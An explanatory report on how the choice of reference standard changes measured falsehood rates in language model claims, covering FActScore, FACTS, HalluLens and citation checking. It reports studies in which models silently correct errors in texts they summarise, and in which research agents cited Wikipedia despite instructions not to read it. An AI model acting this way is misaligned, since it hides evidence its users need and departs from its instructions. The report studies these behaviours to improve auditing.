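# Choosing the reference standard of truth for scoring language model claims

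## What a claim is judged against

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text in which some statements are false. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. People who build, buy or regulate models want to know how common they are, and the usual answer is a percentage. To calculate it, someone has to decide which statements are false, usually by comparing each one with a source such as an encyclopedia, a page of search results, a file the user supplied or an expert's opinion. That source, together with the rules for using it, is the reference standard, and the percentage depends heavily on it.

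In a hypothetical case, a model writes a short biography of a retired music teacher and states that she founded her town's choir in 1987. Her Wikipedia article doesn't mention a choir. The local newspaper's report on the choir's first concert gave her name and that year. The user also gave the model a concert programme to work from, which lists the founding year as 1991. An auditor could not settle the claim using Wikipedia, but would find it correct using the newspaper archive and wrong using the programme.

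*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the source of a widely copied method for scoring model-written biographies, reports that ChatGPT said Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. Wikipedia did not mention the book, but Google Books listed it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

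### From an answer to a list of claims

In this report, a claim is a single statement of fact taken from a model's output and judged on its own. Auditors split answers into claims because a sentence often mixes true and false statements. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces it did not.

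One of their examples shows how much splitting a sentence into claims can change its falsehood rate. A sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four and did not support two. The annotators set the other two aside as irrelevant because they only described shows in which Garcia's appearance was itself unsupported. If "not supported" counts as false, an auditor who judges the sentence as a whole gets a falsehood rate of 100%. An auditor who judges the claims separately against the same source gets 33% (two of six), or 25% (two of eight) if the irrelevant claims stay in the denominator.

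In practice, a model usually splits the text into claims, following instructions that also limit which claims it keeps. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked them. They asked for at most ten claims per article, each of which had to name its subject, state one thing and avoid opinion or hedging. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) also covers answers that are only a name, which the model turns into a claim by adding the rest from the question.

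Splitting can introduce errors. A model can change a sentence's meaning while dividing it, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the resulting pieces can be factual but no longer represent the original. Splitting can also drop hedges, and Liu and colleagues insist that "X is likely true" must not become "X is true" before it reaches the verifier. When human experts revised a model's splits for Min and colleagues, they divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, concludes that results from different splitting policies are not directly interchangeable, because the policy determines which claims are judged and how large the score's denominator is.

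### Three verdicts and a rate

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how to check a set of claims. A retrieval step fetches evidence for each claim from a source such as Wikipedia or a web search, a verifier compares the claim with the evidence, and the verdicts are combined into an overall judgment. The verifier can be a person or a model.

Some procedures allow only two verdicts, supported and not supported. A scheme with three is more informative. The verdict is *supported* if the evidence backs the claim, *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, and *insufficient* if the evidence does not settle it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) uses these categories under slightly different names and takes them from FEVER, a fact-verification dataset published in 2018. Refuted and insufficient are kept apart because failing to support a claim is weaker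 than supporting its negation, as Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) note in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. A two-verdict scheme gives the same label when the evidence is insufficient, as when Wikipedia does not mention the choir, and when it refutes the claim, as the year in the concert programme does.

The measured falsehood rate is the share of claims that count as false under a stated reference standard. Refuted claims count. Whether insufficient claims do is a matter of choice, and the missing-evidence rule records that choice. For articles by the model gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski report 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Those verdicts yield three quite different rates:

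| Missing-evidence rule | Calculation | Measured falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient claims count as false | (refuted + insufficient) / all claims | 31.7% |
| Insufficient claims count as not false | refuted / all claims | 1.2% |
| Insufficient claims drop out | refuted / (supported + refuted) | about 1.7% |

Every row uses the same model, articles and verdicts. A developer could publish the middle figure and a critic the top one, and both would have calculated correctly.

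Valjakka and colleagues tested how a verifier's judgments change when its instructions are built around faithfulness, meaning agreement with a given text, or factuality, meaning agreement with the facts of the world. They used 300 answers that the small model Gemma-2-9B had given to questions with short reference answers. Human annotators, who could look beyond those references, marked 38.0% of the answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 marked 41.3 percentage points more than the humans did under the faithfulness instructions, but came within 0.3 points of them under the factuality instructions. The two sets of instructions differed mainly in how they treated true details that the reference answer left out. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instructions and answers, moved only from 6.7 points above the human figure to 2.3 below it. If an auditor leaves the rule vague, the standard applied therefore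 depends on the verifier.

### Why no auditor observes the true rate

The true falsehood rate is the share of claims that are false. The measured rate differs from it partly because auditors check only a sample of claims. Statistical methods handle this sampling error well. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test with known answers. With 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Checking more answers reduces the error further.

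Errors by the verifier do not shrink in this way. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, s the probability that the verifier accepts a correct one, and α the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. The share that the verifier accepts is then

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Suppose that a verifier accepts 95% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones. If 10% of a model's claims are false, the verifier will reject 12.5%. If 30% are false, it will reject 27.5%. The same verifier overstates the falsehoods of a good model and understates those of a bad one, which makes the two look more alike than they are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states the general point: the raw share is an unbiased estimate only when the judge is perfect. (Strictly, the errors can also cancel by luck, as they would here at a true rate of exactly 20%.)

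If s and α are known, an auditor can correct the figure using θ = (q − α)/(s − α). But the auditor has to learn s and α from outputs that people have already labelled correct or incorrect, and those people also consulted sources, under instructions, with limited time. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that "true" in their formulas means correct under their annotation protocol, which has no independent source of truth behind it. Their two annotators agreed strongly but not perfectly (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The correction therefore recovers the rate that those annotators would have reported had they checked everything, including any mistakes they share with their sources. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for truthfulness standards, accepts this as unavoidable, since "nobody has full knowledge of what's true"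 and every mechanism for deciding it would make errors.

### A formal account

A notation for standards is useful if every rate is relative to some standard. Liu and colleagues offer one with four components, designed to cover the many definitions of hallucination in use.

- A reference world W, which encodes what counts as true. Formally W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states of the world, H a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and R the rules that fix which combinations of state and history are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database, a simulator or a body of facts.
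- A view function V, which selects the part of W that is relevant to a given input x.
- A conflict policy P, which settles what to do when pieces of information within that view disagree.
- A truth function T, which takes the input and a claim and returns *true*, *false* or *unknown*, given W and P.

An output hallucinates, on this definition, if and only if T returns *false* for at least one of its claims.

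Their summarization example has a model condense a news article in which the fictional firm TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations. W is the article, V is the whole article, and P makes it the only authority. The model's summary states the revenue correctly, so T returns *true* for that claim. The summary also says that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised a strong performance, and T returns *false* for both claims. Reaching these verdicts requires no knowledge of the real world.

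In the question-answering example, someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami and adds a remark about the themes of his novels. W is the set of relevant real-world facts from authoritative sources, and P ranks those facts above the model's memory. The claim about the prize is false because Jon Fosse won it, but the remark about the novels is true. V is empty because the model was given no documents, but both claims can still be judged against W.

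That last detail shows that the notation is loose. The definition has V pick out the relevant part of the world, but in the worked examples V is whatever the *model* could see. An auditor instead needs to specify what the *verifier* could see. If the choir's founding date is in a newspaper archive that the standard formally includes, but the search doesn't find the article, the verdict is still *insufficient*. The definition also implicitly sets a missing-evidence rule, under which a claim judged *unknown* is not a hallucination. Min and colleagues, who use only two labels, apply the opposite rule.

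### The four parts of a reference standard

Adapted for auditing, then, a reference standard has four parts.

**Sources** are the texts or people treated as authoritative, as they stood on a stated date. Belikova and Rykov include the date in their notation by writing world knowledge as W with a time index, because a claim about who holds an office can be true in March and false in May.

**Search** is how the verifier finds particular passages to check a claim against. It includes the query, the number of results, and the length of text the verifier reads. Search and sources together determine coverage, the share of true claims that the standard can support.

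A **conflict rule** determines which source to follow when sources disagree. It matters most for contested claims, where sources that people regard as authoritative give opposite verdicts. Sometimes the rule is a single line in a prompt. For example, *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs its verifier, which works from Google results, to answer "not enough evidence" when some results support part of a claim and others contradict that same part.

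**Missing-evidence rule.** This rule determines whether an insufficient claim counts as false, counts as not false, or drops out.

The parts of a reference standard interact. Suppose the sources include both the newspaper report and the concert programme, and the search finds both. Under the *ElementCheck* rule, the 1987 claim counts as insufficient, and the missing-evidence rule then determines how it is scored. Under a rule that favoured newspapers over programmes, the claim would count as supported. An auditor who reports only "we checked against the web" has partly described one part of the standard and omitted the others.

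Most sources fall into four groups. Supplied documents are texts the model received with its task, such as an article to summarize. A fixed corpus is a collection that everyone can consult in the same version, most often Wikipedia. Live search results are whatever a search engine returns on the day of the check. People are the source when the verdict depends on an answer key they wrote, professional fact-checkers, or expert consensus.

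### What the rate is a rate of

Researchers who use very similar procedures disagree about what the resulting number means. Min and colleagues hold that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a knowledge source that end users trust, so they ask whether that source supports a claim, not whether the claim is "globally" true. Their definition assumes that support is not debatable and that the source does not contradict itself, and they accept that it does not apply where facts are debatable or texts often conflict. Liu and colleagues take a similar position. They write that for open questions the reference standard, W, can only be a bounded and versioned source, so the goal becomes "referential consistency" rather than absolute truth. This approach is attractive because two auditors with the same snapshot of Wikipedia and the same rules can check each other's verdicts one by one.

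On the other reading, the rate is an estimate of how often claims are actually true, and the source is only the instrument for measuring it. Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful if what it says matches the world. They want the institution that judges this to be right as often as possible and to recognise its mistakes quickly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", and treats its truth scores as probabilities. Outsiders who checked the benchmark disagreed with 6–7% of its reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes were the checkers' own. That figure estimates the answer key's error if the key is an instrument, but it is irrelevant on a strictly relative reading, where the key is the standard.

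The relative reading is hard to apply consistently. Min and colleagues looked for the Wardere memoir outside Wikipedia, and their error analysis includes a category for cases where Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong. Neither makes much sense if Wikipedia's support is all that matters. The instrumental reading has a harder practical problem, because the auditor has to estimate how often the source is wrong or lacks the relevant information. That requires a better source, which will also contain errors.

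The disagreement matters most for a certified rate, which is a measured rate (or an upper limit on it) that an auditor vouches for. The auditor can vouch directly for the relative number, but most people who see the certificate will take it as a statement about the world. Suppose that the local newspaper prints a correction and the choir turns out to date from 1991 after all. The certified rate is still correct relative to the archive on the day of the audit, but as an estimate of the truth it was slightly too low and should be revised. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators mark many judgments as provisional, keep re-examining them, and reverse the penalty if a statement they penalised as false later proves true.

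## Supplied documents: faithfulness is not factuality

A lawyer who asks a model to summarize a witness statement wants to know what the witness claimed, so the summary should keep the witness's mistakes. An auditor scoring the summary for the lawyer should therefore measure how often its claims match the statement, not how often the witness was right. That rate measures faithfulness rather than factuality, since a perfectly faithful summary can still contain many false claims.

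### Scoring against a given text

When the reference is a supplied text, the four parts of the standard are simple. The sources are closed, consisting only of that text. Search is trivial for a short text because the verifier can read all of it. The conflict rule places the text above encyclopedias, the model's memory and the verifier's knowledge. Under the missing-evidence rule, a claim the text does not support counts as unfaithful, even if it is true.

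*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks that includes FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two other models judge whether the document supports the response. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, unless the claim is one that needs no support. A response also fails if it is too vague to answer the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing.

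Failing a whole response for one unfaithful claim raises the error rate, just as failing a whole sentence does. If a model writes answers of 20 claims each, and every claim independently has a 98% chance of being faithful, about 33% of the answers would fail (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A claim-level audit of the same answers would report about 2% of claims as unfaithful.

The rule that the text prevails does not help when the supplied documents contradict each other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, recommends an earlier test called FaithEval. That test includes such contradictions, as well as texts that lack the answer and texts that contradict common knowledge. *HalluLens* reports that models often answer confidently when the text lacks the answer, and fall back on common knowledge when the text contradicts it.

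### How the terms shifted

The vocabulary comes from research on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished two kinds of unfaithful content. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain, which may still be true.

These definitions apply only when there is a source document. When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying one, researchers had to decide what an answer could be unfaithful to. Two widely cited surveys from 2023, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, extended "hallucination" to cover conflicts with real-world facts. Bang and colleagues object that this merges two problems with different solutions. They use "hallucination" for inconsistency with material the model has had access to and "factuality" for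 correctness judged against an outside authority.

Bang and colleagues also redefine "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". They call a hallucination intrinsic if it departs from the input, whether by contradicting it or adding to it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's *training data*. A true but unsupported detail in a summary is therefore extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' 2020 definition but intrinsic under Bang and colleagues'. A certificate that reports an "extrinsic rate" has to state which definition it uses. Below, both words have their 2020 meaning unless the text attributes them to Bang and colleagues.

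### Four combinations

Suppose that the choir from the earlier example really does date from 1987, and that the 1991 in the concert programme is a misprint. The programme correctly names the music teacher as founder. A user asks for a summary of the programme, and the model might make any of these claims:

| Claim in the summary | Faithful to the programme? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| The music teacher founded the choir. | Yes | Yes |
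| The choir dates from 1991. | Yes | No |
| The choir dates from 1987. | No | Yes |
| The choir dates from 1978. | No | No |

Because the programme's date is wrong, no date the model could give is both faithful and factual. A summary might make two claims, one about the founder and one about the date. If the model copies 1991, the measured falsehood rate is 0% against the programme and 50% against the facts. If it corrects the date to 1987, the rate is 50% against the programme and 0% against the facts.

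Every date in the table that differs from the programme is an intrinsic error, including the correct date. A remark that the choir sings in the town hall every December would be an extrinsic addition if the programme does not mention it, and it would fail the faithfulness test even if it were true.

The model can avoid the dilemma by attributing the date to the programme. "The programme gives 1991" is both faithful and true. A careful writer might add that other records point to 1987. A strict verifier would mark that addition as unfaithful, even though it doesn't mislead anyone about the programme's contents. An auditor who wants models to flag errors should therefore not count labelled corrections as unfaithful.

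### Models that correct their sources

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often models silently correct a source's errors. In their opening example, a teacher asks for a summary of a student's work, which describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A model that corrects this in its summary hides the mistake that the teacher needs to see.

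In one study, researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced entities such as people, places and periods with wrong ones, using two methods. One adds random noise to a word's numerical representation and picks the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. The other asks a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type. Eight models then summarized or rephrased the altered texts. A program counted a "harmful factuality" error whenever the output contained the original entity and not the substitute.

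Most of the swapped entities did not appear in the summaries, which makes the published rates look low. The table gives results for the random-noise method. Its last column recalculates each rate using only the entities that appeared in the summary, whether original or swapped.

| Model | Entities omitted | Corrected, share of all swapped entities | Corrected, share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
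| o4-mini | 81.4% | 7.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 5.4% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 4.8% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 1.9% | 6% |

When GPT-4o mentioned an altered entity, it restored the original about a third of the time without noting the change. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more of these corrections, presumably because they have more factual knowledge. The comparisons within the GPT-4o and Llama families fit that explanation, but o4-mini, a compact model, had the highest correction rate.

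The recalculation also changes a finding about position. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of swapped entities from the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those from the last quarter, a twelvefold difference. Much of that difference arises because summaries leave out most of what comes late in a text. Among entities that the summaries mentioned, GPT-4o corrected 41% of those from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last.

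The result depends heavily on how natural the error looks. With the plausible substitutes, GPT-4o corrected only 2.1% of all swapped entities, or about 10% of those it mentioned. The noise method can produce a word that doesn't fit its sentence, which a model may treat as a typing error. Other parts of the text may also have supported some corrections. When Li and colleagues excluded entities that occur more than once, GPT-4o's correction rate for plausible substitutes in the opening quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7% (from 11% to 7% of those mentioned).

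The prompts in the main experiment asked only for a summary or a paraphrase. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to use only the given text and no inside knowledge, the correction rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell by about half. An auditor who tests faithfulness should therefore use the deployed system's instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer ones, but the same measurement problem applies to any model that has learned information that its source lacks.

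### Training data as the reference

When the user supplies no document, Bang and colleagues treat the training data as the text the model should be faithful to. In their example, a model's training data ends in September 2023. Someone asks it in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is wrong, since Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination under their definition because it agrees with the training data.

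This standard isolates a fault that developers can work on, since a model can hardly know what happened after its training. But it gives users little assurance that a claim is true, because a claim passes if any part of the training data supports it, and training data contains many myths. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence and classify TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality, because a model that repeats a misconception may be reproducing its training data accurately.

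Auditors also can't usually inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For a test of short answers, a model generates 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, with new questions each time so that developers can't train on them. In a checked subset, 97.2% of the generated reference answers were correct. For longer answers, a verifier compares each claim with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues leave out web search because it would bring in facts newer than the training data.

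With this substitution, the test closely resembles the Wikipedia-based scoring of Min and colleagues. If a model learned a true fact from a local newspaper and Wikipedia lacks it, the claim is consistent with the training data but fails the test. In the long-answer test, 71% of GPT-4o's claims were supported. The other 29% may include fabrications, facts from other training sources, and claims whose evidence the search missed, and the score does not distinguish between them.

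In one of their tests, they invent names of animals, medicines, shops and other things, check that nothing with those names exists, and ask models to describe them. The auditor doesn't need to search the training data, because nothing in it could support a description. Averaged over two versions of the test, Llama-3.1-405B treated the invented things as real in 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 42% and Mistral-7B in 86%.

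The short-answer test shows that a faithfulness rate reported without a refusal rate favors models that refuse more questions. Llama-3.1-405B gave wrong answers to 27% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o to 45%, but Llama refused 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Of all the questions, Llama answered 32% correctly and 12% incorrectly, while GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and 43% incorrectly.

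### Citations as the reference

Assistants that search the web often cite pages, and an auditor can score each claim against the page cited for it. This still tests faithfulness, but to a text the model chose.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, scored the same articles against two references. They asked research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports, to write articles on 100 subjects. Each subject had a recent Wikipedia article that had passed the site's "Good Article" review. A model then extracted the statements from each agent's article and checked them against the Wikipedia article and against the pages that the agent itself had cited. These are the results for five of the systems:

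| System | Conflicts with Wikipedia | Conflicts with its own citations | Supported by its own citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 7.6% | 4.2% | 67.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7% | 3.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 10.4% | 6.9% | 61.4% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 10.5% | 3.1% | 67.6% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 2.9% | 7.3% |

LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the most conflicts with Wikipedia of all the systems tested and the fewest with its own citations. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have reported bad sources accurately. A simpler explanation is that the system cited very little, as the last column shows, so its claims had few pages to contradict. If an auditor counted every unsupported claim as a failure, instead of only contradictions, its citation record would go from the best in the study to the worst.

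Both columns are imperfect measures. Wang and colleagues call citation support a supplementary metric because paywalls block some pages and systems place their citations inconsistently. The agents had instructions not to read Wikipedia, but Perplexity cited the target article for 34% of its statements, Gemini-3-pro for 23% and Gemini-2.5-pro for 15%. Those three systems also had the fewest conflicts with Wikipedia, possibly in part because they copied from it. Wang and colleagues removed statements that cited the target article when they measured how much of each Wikipedia article the agents had covered, but do not describe doing the same for the conflict rates.

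Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied everyday use. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same companies. For answers that involved a web search, they split the text into claims and looked for support in progressively wider sets of pages:

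- **The citation directly after the claim** supported 30–46% of claims, depending on the platform and setting.
- **Other pages cited in the answer** supported a further substantial share.
- **Pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite** supported another 14–53% on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- **No retrieved page** supported at least 15–20% of claims, which probably came from the model's memory.

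The measured failure rate depends on which of these sets the auditor accepts. Between 54% and 70% of claims fail if only the adjacent citation counts, compared with about one in five if any retrieved page counts. A reader who clicks on the citation is applying the stricter standard, while a developer who wants to know whether the model invented the claim would prefer the looser one.

Amani and colleagues also had a model rate the factuality of the claims on a scale with a maximum of 5. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, claims supported only by uncited pages averaged 3.33, and claims that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. Support from a source is therefore some evidence of truth, but even the best-supported claims averaged well below the maximum, and whether the supporting page was cited made little difference. The ratings are also rough. When Amani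 and colleagues validated the response-quality scores, the model came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time.

### Outdated and selected sources

An answer can get a perfect score on citation checking as long as the cited page supports it, even if that page is ten years old or is the only one in forty that does. A system that picked its sources to fit its conclusions would therefore score well.

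Models can choose from many more pages than they cite. In data from Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 links per prompt, and its answers cited 13% of all returned links. Grok's searches returned about 41, and its answers cited fewer than 2%. The search tools also narrow the choice before the model receives any results. Reddit and YouTube were the leading domains in the results for ChatGPT and Grok, and neither site appeared in Claude's. These findings don't prove that models choose pages because they agree with them, but they do mean that two assistants could each be entirely faithful to their sources and still give a user different answers.

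Defenders of faithfulness reply that it takes less work to check and that the check is more definite. The auditor doesn't need to find evidence or rank authorities, and a second auditor can read the same text. Bang and colleagues similarly note that the reference for factuality can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas anyone can consult a supplied text.

That is true of the reference, but less true of the verdict. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges in FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings on 76% of responses and GPT-5 on 72%. People had accepted about 79%, so a judge that accepted every response would have agreed with them more often than either model did. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 responses that people had rejected and GPT-5 accepted 22. Cheng and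 colleagues chose these two judges because they balanced false acceptances and false rejections better than the alternatives.

Checking one claim at a time may be easier. Amani and colleagues found 93% agreement between their automated judgments and human ones on whether a page supported a claim. The two figures come from different material, so they don't show that splitting answers into claims caused the improvement.

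### Different rankings on grounding and memory

If faithfulness and factuality were two measures of one ability, models would rank similarly on both. The FACTS suite allows a comparison, because it also includes a closed-book test called FACTS Parametric. Its 2,104 questions have short answers that Wikipedia supports, and the models must answer from memory. These are some of the results from December 2025, with each model's rank among 15:

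| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.2% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% (5th) | 30.6% (10th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% (7th) | 16.0% (14th) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most scores have a margin of error of around two percentage points, so the order of the models in second to fourth place on grounding means little. These margins are too small to explain o3's fall from 4th to 14th.

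Different models still led the two tests in March 2026. Doroshenko (2026), in the leaderboard newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding with 76.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on the closed-book test with 78.9%.

A low closed-book score doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of false answers, because the test counts refusals as failures to answer correctly. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and got only about 16% wrong, the lowest share of wrong answers of any model in the December results. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy, got about 22% wrong, and o3 got about 41% wrong. The questions are also unusually hard, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five openly available models had all failed.

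Google's overall FACTS score averages tests of grounding, closed-book accuracy, images and web search. That may be reasonable for a general ranking, but a buyer who needs faithful summaries would learn more from the grounding score alone. Gemini 3 Pro, the overall leader in December, came fourth on grounding.

### Which certificate for which use

A faithfulness rate can contribute to an estimate of factuality if the auditor also checks the source. Let *u* be the share of claims that depart from the source, *w* the share of those departures that are false, and *e* the share of all claims that faithfully repeat an error in the source. The true falsehood rate is then

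F = e + wu.

A faithfulness audit estimates only *u*. Since *w* cannot exceed 1, the falsehood rate is at most *e* + *u*. If 3% of claims depart from a manual and 4% repeat its errors, at most 7% are false. When a model silently corrects an error, the claim moves from *e* to *u*, so the faithfulness score worsens even though the answer is more accurate.

A user who needs a summary of testimony, a translation, or an extract from a patient's records needs a low *u*. The reader has to see any errors in the original, and a model that corrects them may destroy evidence. Li and colleagues make this case for law, medicine and scientific research. A certificate for these uses should cover only faithfulness, state the type of document tested, and count silent corrections as failures.

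Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects without supplying a document needs assurance that the answer is factually correct. Agreement with the training data is not enough, because the advice may have changed since the model was trained.

Many commercial systems fall between these cases. A company whose assistant answers customers from a product manual can certify faithfulness to the manual and take responsibility for keeping the manual correct, which keeps *e* small. When an assistant searches the open web, nobody has that responsibility for all its sources. Its certificate should report how often the cited page supports the claim, how often a claim has no citation, and, separately, how often the claims are true according to a reference the assistant did not choose.

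## A fixed corpus: Wikipedia and other encyclopedias

Auditors who want a reference that the chatbot did not choose usually use an encyclopedia, most often English Wikipedia, because it is free, broad and open to everyone. FActScore, the biography test by Min and colleagues, made this practice common.

### How FActScore works

FActScore is a measure of how many of a model's claims a knowledge source supports. For a single response *y* and a source *C*:

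f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Refusals drop out of the average.

To apply the formula, Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia articles from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They asked three systems for a biography of each person and split the answers into claims. Annotators then looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. The labelling cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system.

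Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which uses a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023. For each claim, a search program retrieves five passages from the subject's own article. A language model then uses these passages to label the claim true or false.

The method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute and that the source does not contradict itself. It also treats every claim as equally important. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist largely of dates, jobs and places, which they expected to fit these assumptions reasonably well.

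### The 2023 scores

All three systems are now obsolete, but their results show how much the scoring rules matter. The last row of the table gives the falsehood rate, recalculated from the published shares of each label.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
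| Falsehood rate if irrelevant claims count as false | 57.5% | 41.7% | 28.5% |
| Falsehood rate if irrelevant claims drop out | 50.5% | 35.5% | 14.6% |

The annotators' instructions describe irrelevant claims as material to remove from the biography. But the published scores are calculated over all claims, which in effect counts irrelevant ones as false. This matters most for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied results unrelated to the biography's subject. Its falsehood rate falls by half if irrelevant claims are excluded.

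Min and colleagues were surprised that a system with web access scored only 71.5%, so they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims:

| Reason for the verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| Wikipedia lacks something it should mention if the claim were true | 7 |
| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
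| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

Fewer than half of these claims conflict with a specific sentence. For seven of them, the evidence against the claim is only that Wikipedia doesn't mention it, and the strength of that evidence varies. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but her article doesn't mention the film and the film's article doesn't mention her. Since articles about films usually list the cast, that is fair evidence against the claim. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. His article doesn't mention any donations, but this is weaker evidence because few articles would list all of an actor's donations.

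In a separate check, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, and concluded that Wikipedia's coverage is high. With only 30 claims, however, a 95% confidence interval for the share with support elsewhere is about 2% to 27%. Some of the other 27 claims may also be true, since a web search can miss evidence too.

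The automated scorer also ranked human-written biographies far above every model's. But the human texts came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, so the scorer was largely comparing Wikipedia with itself. The result is weak evidence that people write more accurate biographies than models do.

### Disputable and unequal claims

Annotators differed on about 9% of the claims that two people labelled. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of those differences to real ambiguity, so support was open to dispute for roughly 6% of these claims. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor in its title, but according to the text, Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. Annotators also disagreed on whether producing one music video made Chadwick Boseman a producer.

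A 6% ambiguity is tolerable when comparing models that score 42% and 71%. It is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to certify that fewer than 2% of a model's claims are false, because the verdicts on ambiguous claims could determine whether the model passes.

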